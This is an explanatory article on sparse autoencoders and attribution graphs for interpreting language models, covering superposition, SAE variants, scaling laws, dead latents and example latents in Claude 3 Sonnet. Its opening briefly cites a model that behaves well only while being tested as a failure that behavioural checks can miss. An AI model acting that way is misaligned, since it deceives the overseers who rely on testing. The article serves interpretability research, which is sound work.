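# Sparse autoencoders and attribution graphs in mechanistic interpretability: the method in 2024 and 2025

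## What sparse autoencoders and attribution graphs do

Sparse autoencoders and attribution graphs are two methods for studying the inside of a language model, the kind of neural network behind chatbots such as Claude and ChatGPT. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) represents the numbers a model computes partway through its work as a few active units from a large learned dictionary. Researchers hope that each unit stands for something a person can name. An attribution graph traces how such units lead from one prompt to one output. Both methods belong to mechanistic interpretability, the field that tries to reverse-engineer trained networks. Engineers specify how a model learns, but they don't write the mechanisms it ends up with. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) argue in *Understanding AI from the Inside* that studying these mechanisms matters for safety, because methods based only on behaviour can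 miss failures such as a model that behaves well only while people are testing it.

### Inside a transformer

A language model takes in text as tokens, which are words, pieces of words or special characters, and produces new tokens one at a time. The models discussed here are transformers, which turn each token into a vector (a list of numbers) and pass the vectors through a stack of layers. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes this process as a running sum. Each layer reads from the vector at a token position, computes something, and adds the result back in. This running vector is called the residual stream, and at any depth it equals the original token vector plus everything that earlier layers have added. After the last layer, a matrix converts the residual stream into a score, or logit, for every token in the vocabulary. A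 high logit makes that token a likely continuation.

Each layer has two parts. Attention moves information between token positions by reading from one token's residual stream and adding to another's. If a prompt mentions Dallas and the model has to complete the sentence five words later, only attention can carry information about Dallas to the position where the model makes its prediction. The other part, the multi-layer perceptron (MLP), consists of neurons and works on each token position separately. A neuron takes a weighted sum of the numbers in the residual stream, applies a simple nonlinear function to it, and sends the result back to the stream. One such function is ReLU, which keeps positive numbers and replaces negative ones with zero.

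An activation is the vector that a model computes at one layer for one token. It may be the residual stream or the outputs of the neurons in one MLP. A residual stream has hundreds of dimensions in a small model and can have tens of thousands in a large one. An MLP typically has four times as many neurons as the residual stream has dimensions.

### Why single neurons are hard to read

Trying to understand a language model one neuron at a time mostly fails. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) describes a neuron in a small model that responds to a mixture of academic citations, English dialogue, web requests and Korean text. Researchers call such neurons polysemantic. The individual coordinates of the residual stream are even harder to interpret. Rotating the whole space, and every matrix that touches it to match, would leave the model's behavior unchanged, so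 there is no reason to expect any single coordinate to mean anything.

The usual explanation is the superposition hypothesis. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume et al., 2022) set it out and tested it on very small networks. The hypothesis assumes that a model represents features as directions. A feature is a property that the model itself represents, such as a text being in French. A feature present at strength 2 adds twice a fixed vector to the activation, and the contributions of several features add together. A space of n dimensions has room for only n directions at right angles to one another, but the number of directions *almost* at right angles grows exponentially with n. A model that uses those directions can therefore represent far more features than it has dimensions.

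Features with overlapping directions interfere with each other, so when one is active, a measurement along another's direction picks up some of it. If features are sparse, meaning that each is absent from most inputs, overlapping features rarely occur together and there is little interference. Neurons are polysemantic because there are more features than neurons, so features have to spread over several neurons and each neuron takes part in several features.

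The experiment behind the hypothesis trained networks to compress five artificial features into two numbers and then recover them. In the notation of *Superposition as Lossy Compression* (2025), the networks compress the features with x = Wf and recover them with f′ = ReLU(Wᵀx + b), where f lists the strengths of the features and b is an adjustable offset. When the features were dense, the networks learned to give the two most important ones a dimension each and drop the other three. When each feature was absent from 80% of inputs, they represented four features as two pairs of opposite directions. At 90%, they represented all five, arranged in a pentagon. Superposition therefore occurs in at least this kind of trained network, though Elhage and colleagues wrote that it was "very unclear what to generalize to real networks".

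Polysemantic neurons do not prove superposition. Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, point out that even with one feature per neuron and all features at right angles, neurons become polysemantic if the features are rotated away from the neuron axes. Bricken and colleagues give a different example, in which a single neuron is either on or off and there are four equally common situations, A to D, each followed by a different next token. If the neuron fires only for A, the average prediction loss is ¾ ln 3, about 0.82. If it fires for both A and B, the loss is ln 2, about 0.69. The polysemantic neuron predicts better, even though the example involves no superposition. The same group had tried to avoid the problem by training models in which very few neurons, down to one, could be active at once, but the neurons were still polysemantic. They gave up on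 building readable models from scratch and turned to decomposing ordinary ones after training.

### The sparse autoencoder

An SAE is a small separate network that researchers train on the activations of a finished model. In its basic form it takes an activation x and computes

z = ReLU(W_enc x + b)

x̂ = W_dec z + b_dec

The first line is the encoder. W_enc has one row for each unit of the SAE, usually many more rows than x has numbers. Each row forms a dot product with x, which measures how far x points in that row's direction; the offset b sets a threshold, and ReLU switches off whatever falls below it. The second line is the decoder. Each column of W_dec is a direction in activation space, and the reconstruction x̂ is the sum of these directions, each multiplied by its entry in z, plus a constant vector. Training adjusts the two matrices and the two offsets so as to minimise, over a very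 large number of activations,

loss = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ Σ zᵢ

The first term is the squared error of the reconstruction. The second puts a charge on activity in z, and λ sets the rate. Without that charge, as Shu, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *A Survey on Sparse Autoencoders*, explain, an SAE could reproduce its input without separating anything. A higher λ buys shorter lists of active units at the cost of worse reconstructions. Researchers also hold the decoder directions at a fixed length, since training could otherwise escape the charge by shrinking z and stretching the directions to compensate. (Later designs replace ReLU with other activation functions.)

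A latent is one unit of z together with its row and its column, and the full set of latents is the dictionary. Latents are produced by training the SAE, and much of the research on SAEs tests whether particular latents match the features that, if the hypothesis is right, exist in the model itself. The literature often uses one word for both. Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, note that some recent work prefers "latent" but keep "feature" for their own units because they find that it better conveys the units' role in a computation.

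A case small enough to work by hand shows what the encoder can do. Let activations be points in a plane, and let the model have three features, whose directions are unit vectors 120 degrees apart:

d₁ = (1, 0), d₂ = (−½, √3/2), d₃ = (−½, −√3/2)

Suppose training has found exactly these directions, the SAE uses them in both encoder and decoder, and the offsets are zero. Each direction's dot product with itself is 1, and its dot product with either of the others is −½.

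If feature 1 is active at strength 2, then x = (2, 0) and the three dot products are 2, −1 and −1. ReLU sets the two negative numbers to zero, leaving z = (2, 0, 0). The decoder then returns x exactly, even though three features share two dimensions.

If features 1 and 2 are both active at strength 1, then x = (½, √3/2). The first two latents each have value 0.5, which is 1 from their own feature minus 0.5 from the other. The third gets −1, which is set to zero. The SAE therefore picks out the right two latents but gives each half its proper strength, so x̂ is half of x. Better encoder weights would not fix this. To measure feature 1 correctly both alone and alongside the others, the encoder's first row would need a dot product of 1 with d₁ and 0 with d₂ and d₃. That is impossible because the three directions sum to zero, so the three dot products must too. If all three features are active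 at strength 1, they cancel and the activation is the zero vector, the same as if no feature were active, so no decoding method could tell the two cases apart.

The scheme works when features are sparse because such collisions are then rare. If each of the three features is active on one input in a hundred, independently of the others, exactly one is active on about 3% of inputs and two or more on about 0.03%. About 99% of activations with at least one active feature therefore decode perfectly.

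Real activations have many more dimensions, so overlaps can be much smaller than ½, but many features may also be active at once. The number of dimensions needed depends on the decoding method. According to Shi and colleagues, if a single linear map is to recover every combination of active features, the number of dimensions must grow nearly with the square of the number of active features. Nearly linear growth is enough for methods that search for the sparsest explanation of each activation. An SAE applies only one matrix multiplication and a cut-off, without such a search. Bricken and colleagues chose this weaker method partly because a stronger one might recover features that the model itself can't access. An SAE's encoder is built much like an MLP layer, so it should be about as good at separating features. They also chose SAEs because they scale easily to billions of training examples.

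### Two different questions

An SAE describes what a model represents at some layer, while an attribution graph describes how the model computed an output. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which Anthropic's model Claude 3.5 Haiku completes "the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin". The model might get there in two steps, from Dallas to Texas and from Texas to its capital, or it might have memorised an association between Dallas and Austin. A dictionary could show that a latent for Texas is active on this prompt, but not whether that latent contributed to the answer. An attribution graph has nodes for the prompt's tokens, the active latents, the candidate outputs and whatever the dictionary failed to reconstruct, and its edges give the direct effect of one node on another. The graph for this prompt contained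 both the route through Texas and the shortcut from Dallas to Austin.

The two also differ in scope. Researchers train a dictionary once, on varied text, and can then apply it to any prompt, but they build each graph for a single prompt. Lindsey, Ameisen and colleagues, in a joint 2025 account by researchers at Anthropic, Google DeepMind and three other organisations, compare graphs to execution traces, which can show how a model computes 57 + 39 but not, directly, how it adds numbers in general. A graph is also indirect evidence, because its latents come from transcoders, relatives of SAEs that replace the model's MLPs and may reach the same output in a different way. Lindsey and colleagues therefore treat their graphs as hypotheses and test them by changing activations in the original model.

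### From the 2023 papers to circuit tracing

Sparse coding and dictionary learning, the mathematics behind SAEs, are decades older than language models. Two papers in autumn 2023 established their use on transformers. The earlier paper, *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues, 2023), mainly studied the residual streams of two small open models, Pythia-70M and Pythia-410M. To measure how interpretable the latents were, the researchers had a language model describe each one from sample texts and then use that description to predict where else the latent would be active. Latents scored better on average than individual coordinates, random directions and the directions found by two standard statistical methods, principal component analysis (PCA) and independent component analysis. Their lead shrank in deeper layers and had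 almost disappeared by the final one. Individual scores also varied a lot. The first five latents in one dictionary, where the order is arbitrary, scored between −0.11 and 0.57, where 1 is perfect prediction.

The same paper includes a causal test. Given a sentence such as "Alice and Bob went to the store. Alice gave a snack to", the model should continue with "Bob". Cunningham and colleagues ran the model on a version with a different name and copied the values of selected latents from that run into the original one. They counted how many latents they had to copy before the original prediction changed to match the other run's. Changing the prediction took fewer latents than PCA directions.

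Bricken and colleagues, at Anthropic, studied a simpler model in more depth, a transformer with a single layer and 512 MLP neurons. They trained dictionaries of 512 to 131,072 latents on 8 billion activations. Their best-known example is a latent for Arabic script. Such text makes up 0.13% of the training tokens but 81% of the tokens on which the latent is active, and 98% of those on which it is strongly active. No single neuron responds to Arabic script in the same way; the closest match responds to a mixture of non-English languages. When the researchers set the latent to zero, the model became worse at predicting Arabic text. This evidence is stronger because the SAE was trained only on the activations, not on the model's output. A second transformer, trained from a different random start, yielded a latent whose activity correlated with that of the first at 0.91. The researchers say they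 picked this example and a few others because they were easy to check.

In 2024 researchers built dictionaries large enough for commercial models. Shu and colleagues describe how Anthropic applied SAEs to Claude 3 Sonnet and OpenAI applied them to GPT-4. One GPT-4 latent responds to sentences about people's flaws, such as "My Dad wasn't perfect". Google DeepMind also applied SAEs to its open model Gemma 2, and another group applied them to Meta's Llama 3.1. This work did not explain how latents affect one another. In March 2025 Anthropic published two companion papers on that question. Ameisen and colleagues set out the method, which they call circuit tracing, and Lindsey and colleagues applied it to Claude 3.5 Haiku with a dictionary of 30 million latents. Other groups soon rebuilt the tools for small open models. By the time of the joint account, users of the public website Neuronpedia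 had generated more than 7,000 graphs.

### No list of true features

Cunningham and colleagues suppose that every activation is a sparse sum of certain vectors, the network's true features. The goal of an SAE, as they state it, is to learn a dictionary in which each of these features has a close match among the latents. Experimenters can check for these matches directly in a toy model, where they put the features in themselves, but not in a language model, where nobody knows what the features are or even how many there are.

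Researchers can't directly measure whether latents match the model's true features, so they rely on indirect evidence. A low reconstruction error means that the latents can rebuild the activations, but a dictionary of quite different directions might do so too. A latent that responds to one recognisable kind of text may have picked up a pattern in the text that the model does not use. An intervention that changes the output in the expected way is better evidence, but a direction that only overlaps with a true feature, or blends two of them, could have a similar effect. High scores can also mislead. Shi and colleagues cite SAEs that scored close to fully trained ones on several common evaluations, even though their directions had barely moved from their random starting points.

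Bricken and colleagues looked for a single measure of whether an SAE was working. They tried the total information needed to describe both the dictionary and the data, but it did not generally track how interpretable the latents seemed. Instead, they read latents by hand, checked how often each was active, monitored the reconstruction error, and tested their methods on toy models where they knew the answer.

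Part of the trouble is that "feature" has no settled definition. Elhage and colleagues considered three. The first, any function of the input, would count even an arbitrary blend of cat and car. The second, any property that humans understand, would leave out properties that a model may well use but humans don't understand. They leaned towards the third, a property that a sufficiently large network would reliably devote a neuron to, though they conceded that it was slightly circular. It also gives no direct way to check whether a latent is a feature, because it refers to a larger network than the one under study. Bricken and colleagues left open whether models are in some fundamental sense made of features or whether features are only a convenient description after the fact, though they took matches such as the two Arabic latents as a sign that features exist beyond any one model.

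## Reconstruction, sparsity and dead latents

Nobody has a list of a language model's true features, so researchers evaluate a dictionary with measures that don't require such a list. Explained variance is the share of the variation in the activations that the reconstructions capture. L0 is the average number of latents active per token. Downstream loss is the language model's prediction loss when the reconstructions replace its real activations. Researchers also count dead latents, which never or almost never activate. For a dictionary of a given size, a lower L0 usually means a worse reconstruction, so a fair comparison of two designs requires comparing their reconstructions at the same L0.

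### How the basic penalty shrinks activations

The loss of the basic SAE charges for the sum of the latents' values. What researchers want to keep low is the number of active latents, but a count changes in jumps and gives training no slope to follow, so the sum stands in for it. The substitution has a side effect. Suppose a single latent with value z has to reconstruct a single number a. The loss is

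(a − z)² + λz

The slope of the loss with respect to z is −2(a − z) + λ, which is zero at z = a − λ/2. If a = 2 and λ = 0.4, the loss is lowest at z = 1.8, where it is 0.76, compared with 0.8 for an exact reconstruction at z = 2. The latent is active in both cases, so the lower value does not increase sparsity.

Researchers call this shrinkage. The penalty takes the same 0.2 off every active latent, so weak latents lose the largest share of their value. A latent at 0.5 drops to 0.3, and one at 0.2 or below drops to 0. *Improving Dictionary Learning with Gated Sparse Autoencoders* (Rajamanoharan, Conmy and colleagues, 2024) measured shrinkage in trained SAEs by finding the number γ that minimizes squared error when all reconstructions are divided by it. A γ of 1 means no shrinkage. For ReLU SAEs on the MLP neurons of a one-layer model, γ was below 1 and fell further as λ rose.

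To correct the shrinkage after training, the same researchers froze the directions of a trained ReLU SAE and learned only a new scale and offset for each latent. This removed the shrinkage but left most of the gap to their own improved design. The penalty had evidently affected which directions the SAE learned, as well as how strongly it used them.

### Separating detection from strength

The encoder of a basic SAE uses one number to determine both whether a latent is active and how strong it is. Suppose a latent reads 2 when its feature is present, and interference from other features produces readings of up to 0.5 when it is absent. With an offset of zero, the strength is correct, but the latent is often active when its feature is absent. An offset of −0.5 prevents these false activations but reduces the correct strength from 2 to 1.5. The designs that replaced the basic SAE in 2024 all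 avoid this trade-off by choosing the active latents in one step and computing their strengths in another. In the formulas below, p = W_enc x + b is the encoder's reading before any cut-off.

Gated SAEs, the design of Rajamanoharan and colleagues, use two encoders:

z = 1[W_gate x + b_gate > 0] ⊙ ReLU(W_mag x + b_mag)

The first factor is 1 for each latent whose gate is open and 0 for the others. The second gives the latents' strengths, and ⊙ multiplies the two entry by entry. Each row of W_mag is a rescaled copy of the matching row of W_gate, so the second encoder adds few parameters. The sparsity penalty applies only to the gate. Since a jump from 0 to 1 gives no useful gradient, the penalty is applied to the gate's positive values before the jump. Another loss term trains these values to reconstruct the activation through a frozen copy of the decoder, so that the gate learns to open for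 latents that help with reconstruction. When the researchers let this term update the decoder too, the results got worse.

The extra term raises the compute for each training step by half, so the researchers gave the ReLU SAEs 50% more latents to keep the comparison fair. On models of up to 7 billion parameters, Gated SAEs still typically needed about half as many active latents as the ReLU SAEs for comparable fidelity, and their γ was close to 1.

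TopK SAEs drop the penalty altogether. Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, a study from OpenAI, took over the idea from work on image data published in 2013:

z = TopK(W_enc x)

TopK keeps the k largest latent activations and sets the rest to zero. Training minimises only the squared error ‖x − x̂‖², so no penalty shrinks the activations that remain. Gao and colleagues tested for shrinkage by fixing the decoder and the choice of active latents, then searching for the activations that gave the smallest error. The search mostly raised the activations in ReLU SAEs, while in TopK SAEs it changed them less, with no increase or decrease on average. TopK also lets a researcher set L0 directly instead of guessing which λ will produce it.

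Its drawback is that every token gets exactly k latents, however much or little there is to represent. Gao and colleagues consider this probably suboptimal and would rather fix only the average. BatchTopK, a later variant, does so during training. It pools the readings of all B tokens in a batch and keeps the B·k largest:

z_ti = p_ti if p_ti is among the B·k largest readings in the batch, otherwise 0

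Here t is the token and i is the latent. The number of active latents can vary from token to token, as long as the average is k. After training, a fixed threshold replaces the comparison across the batch, so the latents active on one text don't depend on which other texts the SAE processes with it.

JumpReLU SAEs have a separate threshold θ for each latent from the beginning:

z_i = p_i if p_i > θ_i, otherwise 0

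A Gated SAE with shared directions is equivalent to this formula, but it is trained differently. *Jumping Ahead* (Rajamanoharan, Lieberum and colleagues, 2024) adds λ to the loss for each active latent, whatever its value. In the example with a single latent, a = 2 and λ = 0.4, the loss is now 0.4 with z at 2 and 4 with the latent off, so the best z is exactly 2. If a is 0.5, the loss is still 0.4 with z at 0.5 but only 0.25 with the latent off, so the latent should be off.

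On any one activation, moving the threshold θ slightly doesn't change this loss unless a reading lies right at the threshold, so the loss has no useful slope for training θ. Averaged over all activations, though, the loss changes smoothly with θ, and the researchers derived the slope of this average. It is zero when the readings just at the threshold reduce the squared error by as much, on average, as they add to the penalty. Training estimates the slope from readings within a narrow window around θ. If the window is too narrow, the estimate is noisy because few readings fall inside it, and if it is too wide, the estimate is biased.

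The best design depends on the comparison, and the newer designs differ only slightly. On GPT-2 small, with 32,768 latents, Gao and colleagues found TopK better than ReLU and about as good as Gated. In *Jumping Ahead*, Rajamanoharan and colleagues trained SAEs with 131,000 latents on the residual stream, MLP outputs and attention outputs at three depths of Gemma 2 9B. JumpReLU was consistently better than Gated at equal L0 and as good as TopK or slightly better. They call this a mild improvement. TopK and JumpReLU also produce more latents that are active on over 10% of tokens, which tend to be harder to interpret. These make up less than 0.06% of the dictionary, or fewer than 80 latents.

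### Scaling to Claude 3 Sonnet and GPT-4

The two SAE papers of 2023 studied small transformers, which left open whether the method would work on a commercial model. In *Scaling Monosemanticity*, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) trained three dictionaries on Anthropic's Claude 3 Sonnet, with about 1, 4 and 34 million latents. They used activations from the residual stream halfway through the model because it is smaller than the MLP layer, so training takes less compute, and because they expected abstract features in the middle layers. They kept the basic ReLU design but no longer fixed the length of the decoder directions. Instead, they multiplied each latent's sparsity penalty by the length of its decoder direction.

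All three dictionaries used fewer than 300 latents per token on average and explained at least 65% of the variance. Templeton and colleagues first ran many smaller training runs to decide how to allocate their compute. The compute a run needs grows with the number of latents times the number of training steps. With the best split between the two, the loss fell roughly as a power law in compute, so each doubling of compute reduced the loss by about the same proportion. As compute increased within the range they tested, the best number of latents grew somewhat faster than the best number of steps. This loss includes the sparsity penalty at one chosen λ. They had little confidence that it was the best quantity to minimise, but used it because dictionaries with a low loss also tended to have interpretable latents.

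Gao and colleagues studied scaling differently, using TopK to fix the number of active latents so that they could look at reconstruction alone. They trained autoencoders on activations from GPT-2 small and from a series of models with GPT-4's architecture, including GPT-4 itself. They trained their largest autoencoder, which had 16 million latents, on 40 billion tokens of residual stream activations from five-sixths of the way through GPT-4.

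"Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders" argues that the lowest squared error for a given amount of compute, the usual target in scaling studies, isn't quite the right target for an SAE. Unlike a language model, which is useful for its predictions, an SAE is useful for its latents, and a larger dictionary can reconstruct activations more easily whether or not its latents are any better. The researchers therefore also trained dictionaries until the error stopped improving. For GPT-4, the number of tokens this took grew roughly as the number of latents to the power 0.65, so 16 times as many latents needed about six times as many tokens. They didn't have enough compute to do this for the 16-million-latent dictionary.

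For n latents of which k are active, their fitted law for GPT-4 is

L(n, k) = exp(−0.50 + 0.26 ln k − 0.017 ln n − 0.042 ln k · ln n) + exp(−1.32 − 0.085 ln k)

where L is the squared error divided by the error from always guessing the average activation. In other words, L is the share of variance left unexplained. Only the first term depends on the size of the dictionary. At k = 32 it shrinks by about 11% with each doubling of n. The formula gives an unexplained share of 0.36 for a million latents and 0.30 for 16 million, if training runs to convergence. It holds only while k is much smaller than the number of dimensions in the residual stream. Larger language models are also harder to reconstruct: with k fixed, Gao and colleagues needed more latents to reach the same error on them, and the error fell more slowly as they added latents.

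### What the reconstructions cost the model

An unexplained share of 0.3 could be harmless if the missing part didn't matter to the model, or disastrous if it did. Researchers test this by putting x̂ in place of x while the model runs, and measuring how much worse the model predicts the next token. A common way to report the result is the fraction of loss recovered:

1 − (loss with reconstructions − normal loss) / (loss with zeros − normal loss)

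The baseline is a model whose activations at that point are all zero. By this measure, the 16-million-latent dictionary on GPT-4 scored 98.2%.

That figure makes the dictionary look better than it is. Setting the residual stream to zero removes nearly everything the model has computed up to that layer, so the loss with zeros is so high that almost any reconstruction scores well. If the normal loss were 2 and the loss with zeros 12, a dictionary that raised the loss to 2.2 would score 98%, although an increase of 0.2 is a serious loss of quality for a language model. Gao and colleagues therefore also estimated how much compute it would take to train a language model that predicts as well as GPT-4 does with the reconstructions put in. They found that it would take 10% of the compute used to pretrain GPT-4.

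SAEs with the same squared error can differ in downstream loss, because what they fail to reconstruct can matter more or less to the model's predictions. At the same L0 and squared error, TopK SAEs harmed those predictions less than SAEs with other activation functions did.

### Dead latents

A dictionary may have learned less than its size suggests, because many of its latents can be dead. Templeton and colleagues counted a latent as dead if it stayed inactive across 10 million tokens after training. About 2% of the latents were dead in their smallest dictionary, 35% in the middle one and 65% in the largest. The largest dictionary therefore had roughly 12 million live latents out of 34 million. It had eight times as many latents as the middle one, but only a little over four times as many live ones.

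Other groups also use a threshold of about one activation in 10 million tokens, but this threshold is a convention. In the largest Claude dictionary, with fewer than 300 active latents per token, the average latent would be active fewer than 90 times in 10 million tokens. A latent for a much rarer subject could easily never activate in a sample of that size, so some latents that researchers count as dead may only be rare.

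Most latents that die do so because training adjusts each weight according to the slope of the loss. A latent that is off contributes nothing to the reconstruction, and a tiny change to its weights leaves it off, so the slope for those weights is zero. If the latent is off on every input, the reconstruction error never changes its weights. In a TopK SAE, the same happens to a latent whose reading is never among the k largest. Gao and colleagues found that, without countermeasures, up to 90% of latents were dead in dictionaries with 2 million latents on GPT-2 small. The dead latents wasted compute and made the reconstructions substantially worse.

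The oldest remedy is resampling, which Bricken and colleagues used in 2023. Researchers periodically pause training to give the dead latents new starting weights. Changes to the loss can make this unnecessary, at least in smaller dictionaries. Rajamanoharan and colleagues could stop resampling for Gated SAEs with 131,000 latents once they weighted the sparsity penalty by the length of each decoder direction. Templeton and colleagues used the same weighting, but 65% of the latents in their 34-million-latent dictionary were still dead.

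Gao and colleagues combined two other measures. They began training with each latent's encoder row pointing in the same direction as its decoder column, so that a latent initially looks for the same direction it writes. They also added an auxiliary loss. If e = x − x̂ is what the live latents failed to reconstruct, the SAE makes a second attempt using only dead latents, typically the 512 with the highest readings, and calls the result ê. Training then minimises

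‖x − x̂‖² + α‖e − ê‖²

with α usually 1/32. The second term gives dead latents a slope again and pulls them towards whatever the rest of the dictionary is missing. It adds about 10% to the cost of training. With both measures, only 7% of the 16 million latents on GPT-4 were dead. The dictionary therefore had about 15 million live latents, more than Anthropic's had at twice the size, although the two groups studied different models at different depths and with different SAE designs.

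### Activations that fill only part of the space

The part of the model that supplies the activations also matters. Wang, Ge and colleagues (2025), in *Dimensional Collapse in Transformer Attention Outputs*, studied the vectors that attention adds to the residual stream. These vectors have as many coordinates as the stream, but their variation is concentrated in far fewer directions. They measured this using effective rank, the exponential of the entropy of the normalised singular values. It equals the number of dimensions if the activations vary equally in all of them, and falls as a few directions come to dominate. Attention outputs had an effective rank of about 60% of the full dimension, compared with about 90% for MLP outputs and the residual stream. The pattern held for GPT-2, Llama 3.1, Gemma 2 and Qwen 3.

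The difference also shows in the model's predictions. In the middle layer of Llama-3.1-8B, 39.1% of the dimensions of the attention output were enough to recover 99% of the loss, compared with 95.3% for the MLP output and 96.9% for the residual stream. This is partly because the outputs of the attention heads overlap. The matrix that maps their combined output into the residual stream then compresses it further.

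Wang and colleagues examined Llama Scope, a public collection of SAEs for Llama-3.1-8B, and found that SAEs had more dead latents when the activations had lower effective rank. Dead latents were most common in the SAEs on attention outputs at every layer and on the MLP outputs of the last two layers. An SAE normally starts with random directions in the full activation space, so if the activations hardly vary in many dimensions, much of each starting direction lies in those dimensions.

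Their remedy changes only the initial weights. They collect a sample of activations, find the directions in which these vary most, and project the random decoder directions onto the space those directions span. The encoder starts as a copy of the decoder. With 32,768 latents, this nearly eliminated dead latents and gave slightly better reconstruction than the auxiliary loss, without its extra computation. With a million latents, many were still dead, and bringing the share from 87% to below 1% also required changing the optimiser, the algorithm that updates the weights. The usual optimiser, Adam, moves each weight according to a running average of past gradients, so it can keep changing a latent's weights after the latent has stopped activating. They used SparseAdam instead, which updates only weights whose current gradient isn't zero.

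A poor starting point plausibly causes dead latents, since a better one prevented many of them. Wang and colleagues call low rank a key cause in their conclusion, but they also report that they found a correlation and that the mechanism is unresolved. The better starting point makes little difference at sites where the activations already fill most of the space. Low rank also doesn't explain all dead latents. In the 34-million-latent dictionary for Claude, 65% of the latents were dead, even though it was trained on a residual stream, where activations usually have a high effective rank.

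The same experiments show that having fewer dead latents doesn't necessarily improve reconstruction. At a million latents, the auxiliary loss left fewer latents dead than the new starting point did on its own, but its reconstructions were worse. Many of the latents it revived contributed very little.

Public collections such as Llama Scope let researchers make this kind of comparison without training the dictionaries themselves. In 2024, Google DeepMind released Gemma Scope, a collection of JumpReLU SAEs for its open Gemma 2 models. Gemma Scope 2, for the Gemma 3 models, followed in December 2025. Collections are not always directly comparable. For example, Gemma Scope's attention SAEs are trained on the combined output of the heads before the final matrix, while Llama Scope's are trained on the output after it, where the effective rank is lower.

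### What stays unreconstructed

Some of the reconstruction error comes from the encoder, which does not always give the latents it selects the best strengths. When Gao and colleagues kept the selected latents but searched for better strengths, reconstruction improved noticeably for both ReLU and TopK, even though TopK has no shrinkage.

A larger dictionary removes another part of the error, but the fitted law for GPT-4 implies a limit, because its second term doesn't depend on the number of latents, n. With 32 active latents (k = 32), that term is about 0.20, so about a fifth of the variance would remain unexplained however large the dictionary was. With 128 active latents, this floor falls only to about 0.18. The exact values are very uncertain because they extrapolate well beyond the dictionaries that anyone trained, but the law fitted the data much better with a floor than without one.

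Gao and colleagues had not expected an error floor. One possibility they raise is that activations contain some other kind of structure, which a short sum of fixed directions can't capture. Another is that part of each activation is unstructured noise. Enlarging the dictionary reduces error from such noise extremely slowly, because the noise has no recurring directions to learn. The scaling curve can't distinguish between these possibilities. Noise could be left out of an explanation of the model, but another kind of structure would mean that the SAE's basic assumption is incomplete.

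### Good scores from the wrong units

Even a dictionary with almost no reconstruction error may have the wrong latents. Gao and colleagues point out that an infinitely large dictionary with one active latent per token could reconstruct every activation perfectly. It would have a latent pointing in every possible direction and reveal nothing about how the activations are organised.

The three features in a plane from the previous section, whose directions lie at 0, 120 and 240 degrees, show how this can happen with a finite dictionary. Consider a dictionary of 360 latents, one for each degree of the circle, in which only the latent closest to the activation is active. Every activation is within half a degree of a latent, so the error is at most 0.008% of the activation's squared length. If features 1 and 2 are both active at strength 1, their sum points at exactly 60 degrees, and the latent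 there reconstructs it exactly. The dictionary with the three true directions used two latents for the same activation and returned only half of it. The wrong dictionary has lower error and is sparser because it replaces two features with one latent that stands for their combination.

No real dictionary could cover a space of thousands of dimensions in this way, but training rewards a weaker version of this. If two features often occur together, a dictionary with a latent for the pair can use one active latent instead of two each time they do, and a larger dictionary has room for more of these latents.

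Human raters found no clear gain in interpretability to match the gains in reconstruction. In the study of Gated SAEs, raters scored whether each latent was interpretable as 0 (no), 1 (maybe) or 2 (yes), without knowing which SAE it came from. Gated latents scored 0.13 higher on average than ReLU latents, with a 90% confidence interval from 0 to 0.26, so the researchers concluded only that the two were comparable. In the study of JumpReLU SAEs, five raters gave 405 ratings and found JumpReLU, TopK and Gated latents about equally interpretable.

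## What latents respond to

Training doesn't label the latents, so researchers have to work out what each one responds to. They run the language model over a large body of text, record the latent's value at every token, and read the passages where it is active. The passages with the highest values usually suggest an interpretation, and those with medium and low values show whether it also fits weaker activations. Researchers can also add the latent's direction to the model's activations and note which next tokens become more likely. Shu and colleagues call explanations from the first method input-based and those from the second output-based. Both methods produce a short label, such as "references to the Golden Gate Bridge".

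The largest dictionary that Templeton and colleagues trained on Claude 3 Sonnet has a latent that can roughly be labelled "the Golden Gate Bridge". Its highest values fall almost entirely on mentions of the bridge, while lower values also fall on similar bridges, other monuments and related tourist attractions. To test the label, the researchers had Claude 3 Opus rate how well it fitted about 1,000 places where the latent was active, from 0 (irrelevant) to 3 (a clean match). They did the same for three other latents with straightforward labels. The labels fitted the strong values very well and the weak values less well. A weak value might reflect low confidence that the concept is present, or a loosely related idea. It might also come from interference between features, a flaw in the dictionary or a slightly wrong label.

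### One latent from first example to intervention

Another latent in Claude 3 Sonnet shows how a label can change as researchers test it. Templeton and colleagues gave the model a short Python function that adds two numbers, with the variable "right" misspelled as "rihgt". The latent was active almost continuously from the misspelling onwards. It was also active when they made the same mistake in C and Scheme, so it was not specific to Python. But it was inactive when "rihgt" appeared in walking directions in English, so it was not a detector of typing errors in general.

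The latent was active on typos in code, but also on a division by zero and on a function call with an invalid input, neither of which contains a misspelling. In dataset passages where it was active, the researchers found array overflows, attempts to add a string to an integer, and programs that exited with an error code. They settled on the broad label "errors in code", but they suspect that many other latents also represent kinds of error.

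Steering, which changes a model's behaviour by altering its activations along a chosen direction, was used to test whether the latent also affects the output. When the latent was held at three times its highest recorded value while the model read a correct program, the model continued with an error message. When it was held at minus five times its highest recorded value on the faulty program, the model gave the result that the program would have produced without the bug. With an extra Python prompt at the end of the text, the same negative steering made the model rewrite the function with the spelling corrected, although this depended on the details of the wording.

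The researchers derived the label only from texts that activate the latent, so the interventions add support by showing that the latent's effects on the output also fit the label. However, the interventions set the latent to values well beyond any the researchers had recorded in ordinary text, so its effects at its usual strength may differ.

### The catalogue of Claude 3 Sonnet

Templeton and colleagues found latents for famous people, including Albert Einstein, Amelia Earhart and Margaret Thatcher, and for countries such as Rwanda, Iceland and Belgium. Many of the country latents were active on descriptions of the country as well as its name. The Golden Gate Bridge latent was active on the opening sentence of the bridge's Wikipedia article in several languages, including Chinese, Russian and Greek. It was also active on pictures of the bridge, even though the researchers had trained the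 dictionary only on text.

Other latents respond to properties that no single word indicates. One responds to functions that add numbers. It is active on the name "bar" if bar is defined as addition but not multiplication, and it remains active if bar calls another function that adds. When the researchers forced this latent on while the model processed a function that multiplies 1 by 2, the model output 3, with an explanation that the function returns a sum. A latent for security holes in code also responds to images of people getting past security measures, and one for software backdoors responds to images of hidden cameras.

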